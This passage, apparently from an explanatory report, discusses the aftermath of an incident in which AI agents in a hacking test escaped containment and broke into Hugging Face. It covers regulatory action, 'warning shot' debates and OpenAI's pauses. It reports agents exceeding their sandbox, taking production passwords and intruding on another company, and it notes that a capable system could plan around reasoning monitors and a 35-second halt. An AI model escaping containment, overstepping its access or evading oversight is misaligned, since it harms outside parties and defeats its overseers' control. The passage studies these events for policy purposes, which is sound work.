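Regulators could act sooner because they already had the powers they needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly covered documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

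An inquiry or a lawsuit can make carelessness expensive, though it doesn't close a vulnerability. The manufacturer of the insecure cameras saved a few cents, and somebody else paid for the attack. If California wins, an AI company that skimps on containment can expect to pay for at least part of the damage. A court may take years to decide, and much more capable models will be in use by then. In the meantime, fear of a similar suit could change what other companies do, but it could also make them slower to admit to incidents that nobody else has noticed.

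### Whether warning shots work

OpenAI itself called the break-in a warning shot. People disagree about what such warnings are worth, and the months since July provide some evidence.

Helen Toner directs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) pointed out that the public knew about the attack only because the two companies had chosen to disclose it. The White House had begun to expect safety tests before a model's release, but most of the agents ran on a model that was never going to be released. Toner proposed closing this gap by running the same tests on the best models inside each company, perhaps every three months. She suggested that government examiners might later work inside AI companies, as they do inside large banks.

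*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, makes a similar case. It calls for more alignment research, oversight of internal models, mandatory incident reporting, and a larger budget for the government's AI standards centre, which had about $10 million a year. The paper cites recommendations of between $59 million and $100 million.

So far the record supports their hope more for companies than for governments. OpenAI held back its largest training run, at considerable cost, and rebuilt much of its research security. The clearest government actions were a lawsuit and an inquiry under existing powers, and neither gives officials regular information about the models companies use internally. OpenAI has promised to develop standards with other companies, with or without government support, and to argue for international rules on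 when AI development should slow or stop. It would have to persuade its competitors to accept those rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects less from warning shots. It argues that people will draw the wrong lesson about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from incidents caused by weak AI. A company that has caught clumsy agents may conclude that it can catch any agent. The safeguards OpenAI chose partly support this argument. They depend on the model reasoning openly, so that its reasoning can be read, and on somebody noticing a problem in time to use the 35-second halt. They would not necessarily stop a system that understood both measures and planned around them.

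But OpenAI also drew some broader lessons. It paused training twice, and it now wants evidence of safety before it continues. If a developer pauses early enough, the pause works however clever the next model would have been, because it does not depend on outwitting the model. MIRI's objection therefore applies most to the monitoring and least to the pauses. However, both pauses were short, and OpenAI resumed training on the basis of improved defences, which is roughly what someone persuaded by MIRI would have predicted.

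The essayist Gwern has a different worry, that early failures look harmless and become normal. OpenAI's behaviour before July fits this pattern. Its staff saw the message board in May and again in June, and found a serious compromise in early July, but each time the tests continued or soon resumed. According to CNAS, one employee told *Time* that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. The July attack was also easy to dismiss. Astral Codex Ten lists several reasons: the agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off safeguards, and it may have set up the test environment badly. The essay accepts all of these but argues that a misaligned AI was always likely to do harm while following an instruction.

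The pattern partly changed after July. A company outside OpenAI had been harmed, and law enforcement was involved. The much smaller escape in September led to an immediate pause, whereas in June staff had let the test continue after finding the same kind of behaviour. This is evidence against Gwern's view, though only from a few months at one company. A better test will be whether the twentieth or fiftieth incident of this kind gets the same response as the first few did in the autumn.

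Toner and CNAS do not wish for events like this one, but they want to make use of accidents that do happen, as investigators do with plane crashes. Some people object to hoping for disasters at all, and their objection is easy to accept. Hugging Face did nothing to deserve a weekend of intrusion. The agents had obtained passwords to production databases and to the company's messaging system, and nobody could have known in advance that they would stop at test data and code.

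Others say that no disaster is needed, because the dangers are visible beforehand. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on the evidence of its own tests, and Congress had an incident-reporting bill before the break-in. OpenAI had even better evidence in its own records, but it left the July tests unmonitored until someone else's servers had been broken into, like the web administrators in Rescorla's study who patched only after a worm was loose. The danger was therefore visible without a disaster, but OpenAI seems to have needed some outside harm before it responded fully. A rule requiring companies to report what OpenAI's staff saw in late May could have put outside pressure on OpenAI about six weeks before Hugging Face was attacked.
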